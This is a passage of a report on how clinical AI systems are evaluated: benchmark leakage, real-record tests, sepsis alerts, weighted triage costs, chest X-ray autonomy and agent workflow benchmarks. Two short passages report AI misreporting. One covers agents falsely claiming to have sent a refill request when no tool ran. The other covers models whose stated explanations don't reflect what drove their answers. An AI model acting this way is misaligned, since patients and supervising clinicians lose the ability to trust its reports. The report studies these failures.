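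A separate test of whether leaks raise an agent's score was inconclusive. The agent diagnosed 20.7% of cases correctly with real laboratory results, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none. It barely used the results, so the test couldn't have detected a leak. In 175 cases of the kind that laboratory results usually settle, a larger agent scored 4 points higher when the simulator had the full record than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. The researchers chose this subset after the main test and didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

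The case descriptions had a much larger effect. Four language models correctly diagnosed 25.4% of 1,053 cases from a reconstruction of what was on record when the patient arrived, 39.7% from a benchmark-style summary of the same cases, and 45.3% from the discharge history. Deleting disease names lowered all the scores but left the gaps between them unchanged. Other words still revealed the diagnosis, such as "melena", the medical term for black stools caused by bleeding in the gut. In 1,091 patients the team had set aside, accuracy was again higher than with the arrival record, by 11 points with the summary and 18 with the discharge history.

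These figures are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because the database has no notes that an emergency doctor wrote at the time, and a good doctor might have learned some of the extra details by asking. The models were also fairly small, small enough for the team to run on its own servers. Six agents that could order tests gained 7.2 points from the summary and 12.5 from the discharge history, but their ranking barely changed. Benchmarks like these may therefore be reasonable for choosing between two agents but poor for estimating how often either would be right with real patients.

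### Testing on real records

Normand and colleagues used real records instead of scripted patients to test a system that reviews patients' medicines. They chose a deliberately difficult sample of 300 patients. One hundred had at least one standard warning sign for unsafe prescribing, another hundred were similar but had none, and the last hundred also had none, though the system had flagged half of them. After 23 exclusions for poor data, 206 of the remaining 277 patients had a problem that needed action. In this sample, 46.9% of the system's reviews were fully correct, but the share would probably be different in an ordinary GP practice.

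The 178 failures fell into five types:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting confidently on incomplete information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of a drug interaction, without consulting a specialist |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets that together make up the intended dose |
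| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Treating a heart medicine as if it contained an opioid |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe route | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before discussing a replacement |

An exam-style benchmark is good at catching the 25 factual errors. The other failures depend on details that an exam question usually either omits or states outright, such as a patient's frailty or the lack of a 3.75 mg tablet.

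The kinds of failure stayed the same, but the system's scores fell as patients' medical complexity rose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and the number of long-term conditions. A test on simple cases will therefore overstate how well the system performs for the patients who most need a review. But the three measures together explained only 10% of the variation in scores, so a clinic couldn't use them to predict which reviews would be wrong.

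The researchers also ran the system ten times on each patient and found an inconsistency that a single run would have missed. When the system flagged a patient on the first run, it flagged them again in 96.4% of later runs, but when it cleared a patient on the first run, it cleared them again in only 62.9%.

A clinician judged how much harm each faulty recommendation would have caused if it had taken effect without review. About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm, and 7.5% would have caused moderate harm. One, which involved abruptly stopping a heart drug, might have caused severe harm. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that medication reviews may simply offer fewer chances for serious harm than emergency triage does.

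Real records are also limited because they don't include correct answers to grade the system against. The researchers first looked for a substitute in the data, but patients' medicines changed about equally often after reviews that had recorded a problem (30.8%) and reviews that had not (30.2%). They therefore had to rely on the clinician's grading, and could only estimate how much seeing the system's answers had influenced it. Given how inconsistent the system was between runs, they calculated that agreement between the clinician and the system should have been no higher than 87.8%, but it was 95.7%.

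Tests on records also can't show how a system treats people who communicate differently, because records contain no conversation. The team added a line to each record giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and the average scores were almost identical. That is reassuring about the effect of the label, but the test didn't cover the differences in communication that Matos and colleagues found.

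### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals had already learned from an older kind of AI that a developer's test results may not hold elsewhere. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays.

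The usual measure for such an alert is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the alert detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were correct.

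Epic had not miscalculated, but one of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A second problem was that the alert used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names as a possible cause. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the alert may have been partly repeating the doctor's judgement. This is a form of the hindsight problem in the agent benchmarks.

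Epic released a new version of its sepsis alert in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the encounters that the alert flagged involved sepsis. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more cases than it expected, or give its staff far more false alarms.

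### Shadow testing

Shadow testing lets a hospital find such differences before anyone acts on the output. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) shadow-tested a model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant is obstructed. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than chance, but no infant's care had depended on its predictions. The live cases differed from the development cases in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

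Many shadow tests are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 eligible studies and no formal guidelines for running such trials. Most of the studies reported technical scores such as the AUC, and far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was wrong with the patients on site.

The method also suits some systems better than others. A program that reads X-rays can run unseen beside a radiologist, but a chatbot can't question a patient without the patient knowing. Developers can replay a recorded consultation to the chatbot, but the patient in the recording is answering someone else's questions, so the replay can't show what the chatbot would have failed to ask. Researchers can withhold part of a system's output, as they did with AMIE's treatment plans in the Boston clinic study, but then they don't learn how clinicians would react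 to that part.

### Which parts of a failure profile carry over

Comparisons between systems probably carry over to real patients best when the input is a record or an image. The agents in the hindsight study ranked in nearly the same order when their cases became harder, and Epic's second alert outperformed the first at every site. We have less reason to trust rankings that depend on conversation. Zhu, Li and Mao cite *PULSE-CARE* (2026), an audit in which agents' scores changed substantially when testers switched patient simulators.

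The types of error found in simulation are likely to occur with real patients too. A system that ignores chest pain when a cooperative simulated patient reports it clearly is unlikely to do better when a tired person mentions it in passing, so failing an easy simulated test is more informative than passing one. Errors that depend mainly on the software, such as claiming to have sent a refill request when no tool has run, should also carry over well, although this is an inference from how they arise. Simulation will still miss some types of error, because testers can only simulate behaviour they have thought of or seen.

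Error rates are the simulated results that predict behaviour with real patients least well, because they depend on what patients volunteer, how many are seriously ill and how the hospital records its data. Patwardhan (2026) found in simulated tests that a symptom checker's main weakness was under-triage, but warns that the synthetic cases and the deliberately high share of some urgency levels may not reflect real use. Severity ratings are little better, since most are a clinician's estimate of hypothetical harm. Patient records can show some differences between groups, such as those linked to the complexity of a case, but only real conversations can show which people a chatbot serves badly because of how they talk.

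The most useful missing evidence is a study that tests one conversational system on simulated patients and then on people who are actually ill, scoring both for the same errors. Bean and colleagues came close, but their participants were acting and their models are now two years old. Newer models are much better at recognising clear emergencies in simulation. The gap between simulated and real performance may have narrowed, or the simulated tests may have become too easy to show it.

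## How does a failure profile show which clinical role a system suits?

Even rough error rates can be enough to choose a clinical role, because the choice depends mostly on which errors a system makes and how serious they are in that role. A clinic can first set a limit on each type of error that is unacceptable in the role and drop any system that exceeds a limit. It then gives every other type of error a weight based on how serious it is compared with a common minor error, such as a needless referral. For each system, it multiplies the number of errors of each type by that type's weight and adds up the results, then compares the systems' totals.

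Which errors are intolerable depends on the role. Falsely claiming to have sent an order is intolerable in an agent that renews prescriptions, but a missing sentence is probably tolerable in a scribe's note that a doctor corrects the same day.

### A worked example

Suppose two systems rate the urgency of the same 1,000 callers, 50 of whom have an emergency. System A misses 2 emergencies and needlessly refers 300 people. System B misses 10 and needlessly refers 50. For comparison, the table includes a rule that refers every caller without asking any questions.

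| | System A | System B | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Needless referrals | 300 | 50 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 94% | 5% |
| Total cost if a missed emergency counts as 10 needless referrals | 320 | 150 | 950 |
| Total cost if it counts as 100 | 500 | 1,050 | 950 |
| Total cost if it counts as 500 | 1,300 | 5,050 | 950 |

Accuracy weights all errors equally, so it strongly favours B. If a missed emergency is as bad as *w* needless referrals, A's weighted error total is 2*w* + 300 and B's is 10*w* + 50. The totals are equal when *w* is 31.25. Above that, A has the lower total, and above 325 the clinic would do better to refer everyone.

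System A suits a night-time phone line where a nurse calls back everyone the system flags. Callers it rates as routine stay at home, and nobody checks on them until morning. Most people would consider a missed heart attack worse than 32 unnecessary calls from a nurse.

B suits a walk-in clinic where the system only decides the order of the queue and a nurse sees everyone within half an hour. A missed emergency then means only a short wait, so it carries much less weight than on the phone line. Over-referral also does more harm here. A would move 348 people to the front, only 48 of them emergencies, and the emergencies would wait behind the others. B would move 90 people to the front, 40 of them emergencies.

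The break-even weight also depends on how common emergencies are. If each system kept the same miss rate and over-referral rate, the weight would rise from 31.25 to about 163 if only 10 callers in 1,000 had an emergency, and fall to about 6.6 if 200 did. Two clinics that give a missed emergency the same weight could therefore rightly choose different systems if emergencies are more common at one than the other.

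Checking whether a system meets a limit on intolerable errors takes a larger test than this one. If the phone line's limit were one missed emergency in 20, A would pass with a miss rate of 4%. But a system with a true miss rate of one in ten would, by chance, miss two or fewer of 50 emergencies in about one test in nine. A clinic should test a system on many more emergencies than it expects to see in a normal week before relying on such a limit.

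### Triage weights in Nigerian clinics

Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, compared triage models by total cost. Both work for Iyawo Health, a company whose AI platform serves 50 primary health centres in Nigeria. They used the statistics of 1,200 real visits to create 200 fictional patients with fever, and used clinical guidelines to assign each patient a correct decision. The centre should treat 40 of them itself, refer 60 to a hospital the same day and refer 100 immediately. Their "balanced" cost table looks like this:

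| Correct decision | System says treat here | System says refer today | System says refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Keeping an emergency at the centre carries 20 times the penalty of sending a mildly ill patient to hospital later that day. A needless immediate referral has a penalty of 3 because it takes up scarce hospital capacity. The researchers also made an "emergency-focused" table for places where hospitals have room, which sets the penalty for the worst error at 50 and gives over-referral a low penalty. A "system-sustainability" table, for places where hospitals are nearly full, raises the penalty for a needless immediate referral to 8.

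The best choice was different in each scenario. In the emergency-focused scenario, the rule "refer everyone now" had the lowest average cost per patient (0.70), ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.91). In the system-sustainability scenario, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest cost (1.31). In the balanced scenario, Gabriel and Olawuyi ranked Llama 3.3 70B first (1.86) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second (1.91).

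The published result for the balanced scenario looks wrong. Applying the cost table above to the paper's error counts gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average cost between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on how urgently it referred the patients it should have kept. Llama 3.3 70B gets between 0.91 and 1.00, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have won. The main finding holds, because each of the three scenarios would still have a different winner, but the published totals aren't a sound basis for choosing a model.

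Llama 3.1 8B's win is a good argument for setting limits before adding up penalties. It rated 77 of the 100 emergencies as "refer today", so patients with suspected meningitis or sepsis could have waited up to a day. It won because that scenario penalizes over-referral heavily, and it barely beat a rule that refers everyone today (1.33). Gabriel and Olawuyi consider a model fit to deploy if it scores below 1.5, which it did. The company's earlier safety score would not have revealed the problem, because it counted any referral of an emergency as safe and gave all three models 100%.

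Half of the fictional patients had emergencies, a far higher share than a clinic would see, and the invented example shows how much that share matters. Gabriel and Olawuyi call their weights illustrative and say that a health system would have to set its own.

### Weaknesses that a triage score leaves out

Most profiles contain more than triage errors, and the best system also depends on the ability a role requires. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses, Claude Fable 5 had the best score once confidence counted, and Muse Spark 1.1 was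 best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. A hospital that wants suggestions for a radiologist to check might choose Gemini 3 Pro, while one that wants a system to work alone on easy cases should closely consider Muse Spark 1.1. The same pattern appears in administrative work, where some agents that lead in one role on the benchmark χ-Bench fail in another.

A supervisor who checks a system by reading its explanations needs those explanations to reflect what decided the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this on six models with 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. From these and other tests, they gave each model its own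 weakness and its own advice for the people who supervise it:

| Model | Accuracy | Main weakness | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | Relies on shortcuts, especially in easy questions | Have a person check each concept it cites |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | Most misleading when it keeps giving the same answer | Don't treat a repeated answer as a sign of quality |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 82% | Explanations vary from run to run | Check the reasoning every time |
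| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | The concepts it cites rarely affect its most consistent answers | Avoid it where users need trustworthy explanations, unless they add checks |
| MedGemma | 87% | The concepts it cites matter less when it is confident | Check the concepts it cites |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | Changes its answer after about half of rewordings | Test it much more before any clinical use |

These weaknesses matter in some roles and hardly at all in others. OpenBioLLM would be a poor choice for any role where patients describe symptoms in their own words. MiniMax-M2.5 would be a poor choice for advising a doctor who reads its reasons to decide whether to trust it, but its weakness would matter less if the doctor reached a diagnosis first and only compared answers. Bolla and colleagues thought that none of the six systems was suitable for unsupervised use.

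The deletion test probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used it. Redundant clues could also explain one of the study's most surprising results, that correct answers depended less on the cited concepts than wrong answers did, because easy questions tend to have more clues and more correct answers. Still, a doctor reading a fluent explanation can't tell whether it belongs to the 23% or the rest.

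Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, used a system's failure profile to propose a clinical role for it. They connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a training simulator in which a virtual patient gets worse if the player is too slow. The agent played four cases 60 times each. They compared its performance with about 14,700 attempts by medical students and with that of one emergency physician who played each case once.

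In the three emergency room cases (pneumonia, stroke and heart failure), the agent finished 95% of attempts successfully and the students 89%. The agent took an average of 303 seconds, compared with the students' 484, and its diagnoses were about as accurate. But it carried out only 22% of the recommended conversation with the patient, while the students carried out 62%. In the two cases that the physician completed, the agent's tests cost an average of $660 and the physician's $346. The agent was also less reliable in the pneumonia case, choosing the expected diagnosis in only 55% of attempts and mostly sepsis in the rest. Sepsis is a defensible answer for a patient whose pneumonia has led to it, but the simulator marked it wrong.

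Meincke and colleagues propose three uses for such a system: sorting patients quickly when a hospital is overwhelmed, watching a physician's work as a "second pair of eyes", and guiding a medic or bystander where there is no physician. They reject leaving patients alone with it. Wharton's own summary, in Knowledge at Wharton, emphasizes the second use most. That use fits the failure profile in one respect, because the physician talks to the patient and the agent's poor communication stops mattering.

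Other errors matter more in this role. An agent that spends nearly twice as much on tests as an expert may keep prompting the physician to order more of them. The physician also needs to know when to listen to the agent, and Meincke and colleagues address this with their finding that the agent's confidence tracks its accuracy.

Most of that finding follows from how the researchers measured it. They grouped the agent's estimates by the probability it gave to the *correct* diagnosis, and found that the agent was always right when this was above 60%. But a diagnosis with more than half of the probability must be the agent's first choice, so the agent could not have been wrong in those cases. A physician doesn't know the correct diagnosis and sees only the probability the agent gives its first choice, so the researchers would have had to test that instead. They also never tested the agent beside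 a physician. The study gives reasons to try the role in a simulator, with physicians who receive the alerts, before trying it in a hospital.

### Narrowing the operating domain

A clinic can also change the failure profile by restricting a system to cases that it handles reliably. Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays is the best-studied example. A program that reports every chest X-ray can call an abnormal X-ray normal or a normal one abnormal. If it reports only the X-rays that it rates as clearly normal and sends the rest to a radiologist, a false alarm no longer leads to a wrong report, because the radiologist reads that X-ray. The only error that the program can still make alone is to call an abnormal X-ray normal.

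The developer can make that error rarer by setting a stricter threshold, but the program then clears fewer X-rays. In a study by Plesner and colleagues (2024), described in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, a program at its strictest setting missed 0.1% of X-rays with notable findings and cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. At a looser setting it missed 1% and cleared 47.1%, and at the loosest it missed 2% and cleared 52.7%.

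In a hospital with equal numbers of notable and unremarkable X-rays, the first relaxation saves a radiologist about 25 readings for each extra miss, and the second saves fewer than six. The original radiology reports had caught only 87.2% of the notable X-rays, so the program missed far fewer at all three settings. But its misses were potentially more severe on average, which is a reason to require a higher sensitivity from the program than from a radiologist. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Plesner estimated that the method could have reported more than 20% of all the hospital's chest X-rays.

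The newest large test, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), ran a commercial program silently at five NHS hospital sites for 12 months. The program analysed 63,083 adult X-rays and called 12,422 of them normal, a similar share at about 20%. Software that sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal marked roughly 750 of those as abnormal, but 412 of these labels were wrong. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions.

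Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 out of *all* the X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the program cleared, the rate is 31 out of 12,422, or about one in 400. Hospitals would avoid about 400 radiologist reports for each significant miss. The count of misses may be too low, because an abnormality that both the program and the radiologist overlooked would not show up as a disagreement. ChestLink, which is certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, did somewhat better in a study described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. It cleared 26.5% of normal X-rays and made 15 clinically significant errors, about 0.15% of those it cleared.

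The patients a system sees matter as much as its threshold. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of autonomous programs. They estimated that the programs detected 99.9% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared nearly all normal ones in the general population, but detected 96.2% and cleared only about 70% in hospital patients. However, the individual general-population studies detected 99.9%, 97.2% and 66.7% of abnormal X-rays, so the combined figure matches only the best study, which Vasilev also led. The reviewers conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, which seems too strong given that they rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias.

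These figures, like accuracy, look better when the condition is rare. In the 66.7% study, the program cleared 99.8% of more than a million X-rays, and only about one in 1,000 of those it cleared was abnormal. But the whole set had only about 3,000 abnormal X-rays, and the program cleared a third of them. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department where 99.7% of patients whom an AI cleared of a collapsed lung didn't have one, although the AI had found only three of the four cases. The review warns against applying such figures to a setting like major trauma, where the condition is more common. A hospital should ask for both the share of abnormal X-rays that the program misses and the share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal.

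Setting the limits of the domain also requires a definition of "normal". Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that there is no standard one. Some studies count any chronic change as abnormal, while others allow minor findings, and some changes are expected after an operation. The reason for the X-ray also matters, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and a program that sees only the image can't recommend one. Nash and colleagues also note that UK radiation rules currently require a human to sign off each report, so autonomous reporting is illegal there whatever the system's failure profile.

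Narrowing the domain also shifts some of the burden onto radiologists. They would get a smaller share of easy X-rays, which Nash and colleagues expect to be more tiring, and might lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like. A Singapore clinic has tried an intermediate role. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a programme there in which a family doctor can act at once on an X-ray that the AI calls normal, but a radiologist still reports every X-ray by the following day. In this role, a miss by the same program would usually cause a delay of about a day, so the clinic can accept a weaker failure profile than a hospital where nobody rechecks the AI's normal results.

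Evidence that a program works in one clinical role doesn't necessarily support using it in another. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for a program that reports clearly normal mammograms alone, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reported. The certification covers only organised breast screening, where about 97% of images are normal, and excludes women with symptoms. If cancer detection or recall rates at a site move outside set limits, radiologists there go back to reading every mammogram. Yet the main study behind the certification, with 463,094 women in Germany, tested radiologists who used the program as support. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it and still read every image. The study therefore doesn't show how many cancers the program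 would miss alone.

### Who should set the weights

The totals depend on how many needless referrals a missed emergency is worth. This is a value judgement that no measurement can settle, but a clinic can't avoid making it. If it puts system B on the night-time phone line, it has decided that a missed emergency matters less than 31.25 needless referrals, even if nobody realises it. If it ranks systems by accuracy, it has counted a missed emergency as no worse than one needless referral, which almost nobody would defend.

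A clinic rarely needs an exact weight for a missed emergency. If one committee member thinks a missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless referrals and another thinks 300, they can still agree on system A. If their estimates range from 10 to 100, the choice depends on the weight, but they may be able to narrow the range by finding out how long a missed patient usually waits for help, how many of those patients die or suffer lasting harm, and how much of a nurse's time a needless referral takes. Meincke and colleagues reported speed, cost, accuracy and communication separately, which is reasonable for researchers, but a hospital that has to choose one system must eventually weigh them against each other.

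Adding up the harm from errors has two more serious weaknesses. First, the harm from one error can depend on how many others occur. The three-hundredth needless referral does more harm than the first if the emergency department is already full, so the clinic should cap referrals as well as weighting them by harm. Second, a total doesn't show who is harmed. A's 300 needless referrals each take up a person's afternoon, while B's eight extra missed emergencies might kill eight people, most of whom might belong to the same group. A clinic should therefore calculate totals separately for each group of patients and apply its limits to each one.

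The developer shouldn't set the weights alone, because it could choose, perhaps without noticing, weights that favour its own product. The organisation responsible for the patients' care should set them together with patients, the clinicians who review the output, and the emergency department that receives the referrals, because the errors affect all of them. It should set and publish the weights before it sees any test results. Regulators are better placed to set the limits on intolerable errors, since a missed heart attack is equally unacceptable everywhere. For chest X-rays, Nash and colleagues propose a group of radiologists, radiographers, other clinicians, regulators, companies and patients, and want professional consensus or regulatory guidance to define "normal".

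Patients need a real say in this because their views can differ from those of the people who run the services. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), a UK commission on healthcare AI found that the public broadly supports it if there are strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is in use. Neither finding gives an exact weight for an error, but both suggest that many patients would consider an error worse if no person had a chance to catch it than if a doctor made it.

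The organisation also has to revisit the weights it gives to errors when it changes the supervision. An error that a reviewer catches takes a few minutes to fix, while one the reviewer misses does as much harm as if nobody had reviewed it. The right weight therefore depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch.

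## Which steps of a clinical workflow are too fragile to run without a person?

Reviewers can't catch every error and their time is expensive, so a clinic has to decide which steps of a task they should check. Renewing a prescription or following up after an operation takes many steps, and an agent can be reliable at most of them and poor at one. An agent saves hardly any work if a clinician checks every step, but when the clinician checks only the finished result, an early mistake may already have caused harm.

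Four tests help to find the steps that need a person:

1. The agent often fails at the step, or gets the same case right on one run and wrong on the next.
2. An error at the step spreads to later steps.
3. Nobody can undo the step.
4. A failure at the step is hard to see.

A step that meets only one of these tests can usually run alone. An agent might fail to read one in five photographs of pill bottles, but if the software detects that the label is unreadable, it can ask for another photograph, with only a one-minute delay. Sending the pharmacy an order for the wrong patient is much worse, even if it happens only once in several thousand orders. The order looks normal, the pharmacy acts on it, and the patient may take the tablets before anyone notices. That step needs a person, or a software check that doesn't depend on the agent.

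### Scoring each step

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a formal engineering method for this kind of question. A team lists the steps of a process, the ways each step can fail and the effects of each failure. The method began in the US military in the late 1940s, and hospitals now use it for processes such as giving chemotherapy. The hazard analysis that Ufonia's researchers used for conversations starts instead from what a system should say to a patient.

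The team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure happens. Detection is how likely people are to miss it, so 10 means that nobody would notice in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Here are two invented failures in an AI follow-up call:

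| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent records the wrong date for a routine check-up | 3 | 9 | 5 | 135 |
| The agent misses the signs of a blood clot in the leg | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the wrong date above a clot that could kill the patient, because the scores are themselves ranks and their product isn't a meaningful quantity. On one scale common in car manufacturing, an occurrence score of 4 means about one failure in 10,000 and a score of 8 means about one in 50, so doubling the score represents a 200-fold increase in frequency. The weighted totals for comparing triage systems avoid this problem because they use actual error counts.

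Multiplying the scores also lets a good score in one column offset a terrible one in another. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the multiplication with a table that puts severity first. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a version for hospitals that multiplies only severity and frequency, then checks whether the failure would stop the whole process, whether a safeguard already exists and whether the failure would be obvious. That version is a better model for AI agents, but it still assesses failures one at a time and doesn't show how likely the whole task is to succeed.

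### How small error rates add up

If the steps of a task are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their individual chances. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 21-step task about 34% of the time (0.95²¹). At 99% per step it completes the task about 81% of the time, and it needs about 99.5% per step to complete it 90% of the time.

Real steps are rarely independent, so these figures are only illustrations. If the same difficult cases cause most of the errors, the failures overlap and the agent completes more tasks than multiplying the success rates of the steps suggests. In the extreme, the agent would fail every step on one case in 20 and complete the other 95%. An agent that finds and corrects its own mistakes also does better. But agents can get worse as a task goes on, as one did during the simulated six-hour hospital shift. In IT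 work, the analyst firm Signal65 found that the best model it tested completes 98.6% of single jobs but only about 90% of five-step workflows. Multiplication would give 93%, which is close. The firm also counts steps in which the model looks up information.

An error can also cause further errors. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 170 failed runs by agents doing non-medical work, such as handling shop returns and diagnosing faults in cloud services. They marked the errors in each run and identified the first one from which the agent never recovered. They found 295 errors, almost seven per run, in 44 failed runs by a system that browses the web and handles files, and 52 errors in 39 failed runs by an AI shop assistant.

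When a run contains seven errors, the last and most visible one often doesn't show where things went wrong. The best place for a check is at or before the error from which the agent can't recover. People took 20 to 24 minutes per run to find that error, so a clinic could do this for a sample of failures but not for every case. The most common causes included misreading a tool's output and departing from the instructions or the plan. A clinical agent can likewise misread a laboratory result or depart from a treatment protocol.

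### χ-Bench and the paperwork of American healthcare

Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, tested agents on long administrative and nursing workflows. The benchmark came out in May 2026 and has 75 tasks, 25 in each of three domains:

- Prior authorisation. A hospital or clinic asks the patient's insurer to approve a treatment in advance. According to PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), most US health plans require this for some services and medicines, to keep care in line with guidelines and to control costs. The agent checks the patient's cover, collects evidence from the record and submits the request.
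- Utilisation management. This is the insurer's side of the same process. The agent compares the request with the insurer's policy, takes it through nurse and physician review, and issues a decision.
- Care management. The agent acts as a nurse who phones patients with serious or long-term conditions. It invites them to join a support programme, assesses those who agree and writes a care plan.

The agent works in a simulator with 20 healthcare apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents, which the team developed with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish a task. The agent can't change a step after submitting it or handing it to the next role. A run passes only if it satisfies both fixed checks on the agent's actions in the apps and an AI judge that applies a marking scheme.

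Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and agent software, three times on each task. The best was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, which passed 28.0% of its runs and passed 18.7% of the tasks all three times. Its results varied a great deal between domains:

| Domain | Runs passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 18.7% | 24% | 12% |
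| Utilisation management | 41.3% | 44% | 40% |
| Care management | 24.0% | 48% | 4% |
| All tasks | 28.0% | 38.7% | 18.7% |

In utilisation management, the agent was consistent on 24 of the 25 tasks, passing ten every time and failing 14 every time. In care management, it passed 12 tasks at least once, but only one of them all three times.

When an agent consistently fails the same cases, a clinic can find out what those cases have in common and exclude them from the agent's operating domain. When it passes a case on one run and fails it on another, no rule about cases will separate the good runs from the bad ones, so someone has to check each result. Running the task several times and keeping the best attempt won't solve this if each attempt ends by submitting a request or phoning a patient. Some of the inconsistency in care management may come from the simulated patients, since a language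 model plays them and may respond differently each time.

The scores depend somewhat on the judge. The original judge, Claude Opus 4.7, is from the same family as the winning model. When the researchers used GLM-5.2, a model from another company, as the judge instead, Opus 4.6's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. A healthcare worker who had no part in building the benchmark completed 13 of 15 tasks, which suggests that most of the tasks are feasible, though this is a small sample from one person.

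### Adding a second agent or more cases

In the main test, software simulates the insurer's side of a prior authorisation. Chen and colleagues also ran 23 of these tasks with a second agent as the insurer, using GPT-5.5 for both agents. The pass rate was 30.4% when the hospital's agent worked alone and 0% with two agents.

Zero passes is less surprising than it sounds, because a run now passed only if both sides did everything right. If two agents each pass about 30% of cases independently, both would pass about 9%, or two cases in 23, so getting zero by chance isn't very unlikely. How the runs failed is more informative. In 18 of them, the insurer's agent never completed the medical director's decision. Five tasks required a phone discussion between the hospital's doctor and the insurer's doctor, but neither agent asked for one in any of them, and two such discussions took place in cases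 that didn't need one. The agents mostly failed where one role had to pass the case to another, so a hospital and an insurer that both automate this process should expect cases to stall between them.

When agents received all 25 tasks from a domain in a single session, their average pass rate fell to 3.8%. They opened a median of 21 cases at once, saved partial work on many and finished few. A clinic can avoid this by starting a new session for each patient.

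### Where the runs failed

Across all 30 combinations, 5,886 runs failed. Chen and colleagues assigned each one to a single category:

| Category | Share of failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
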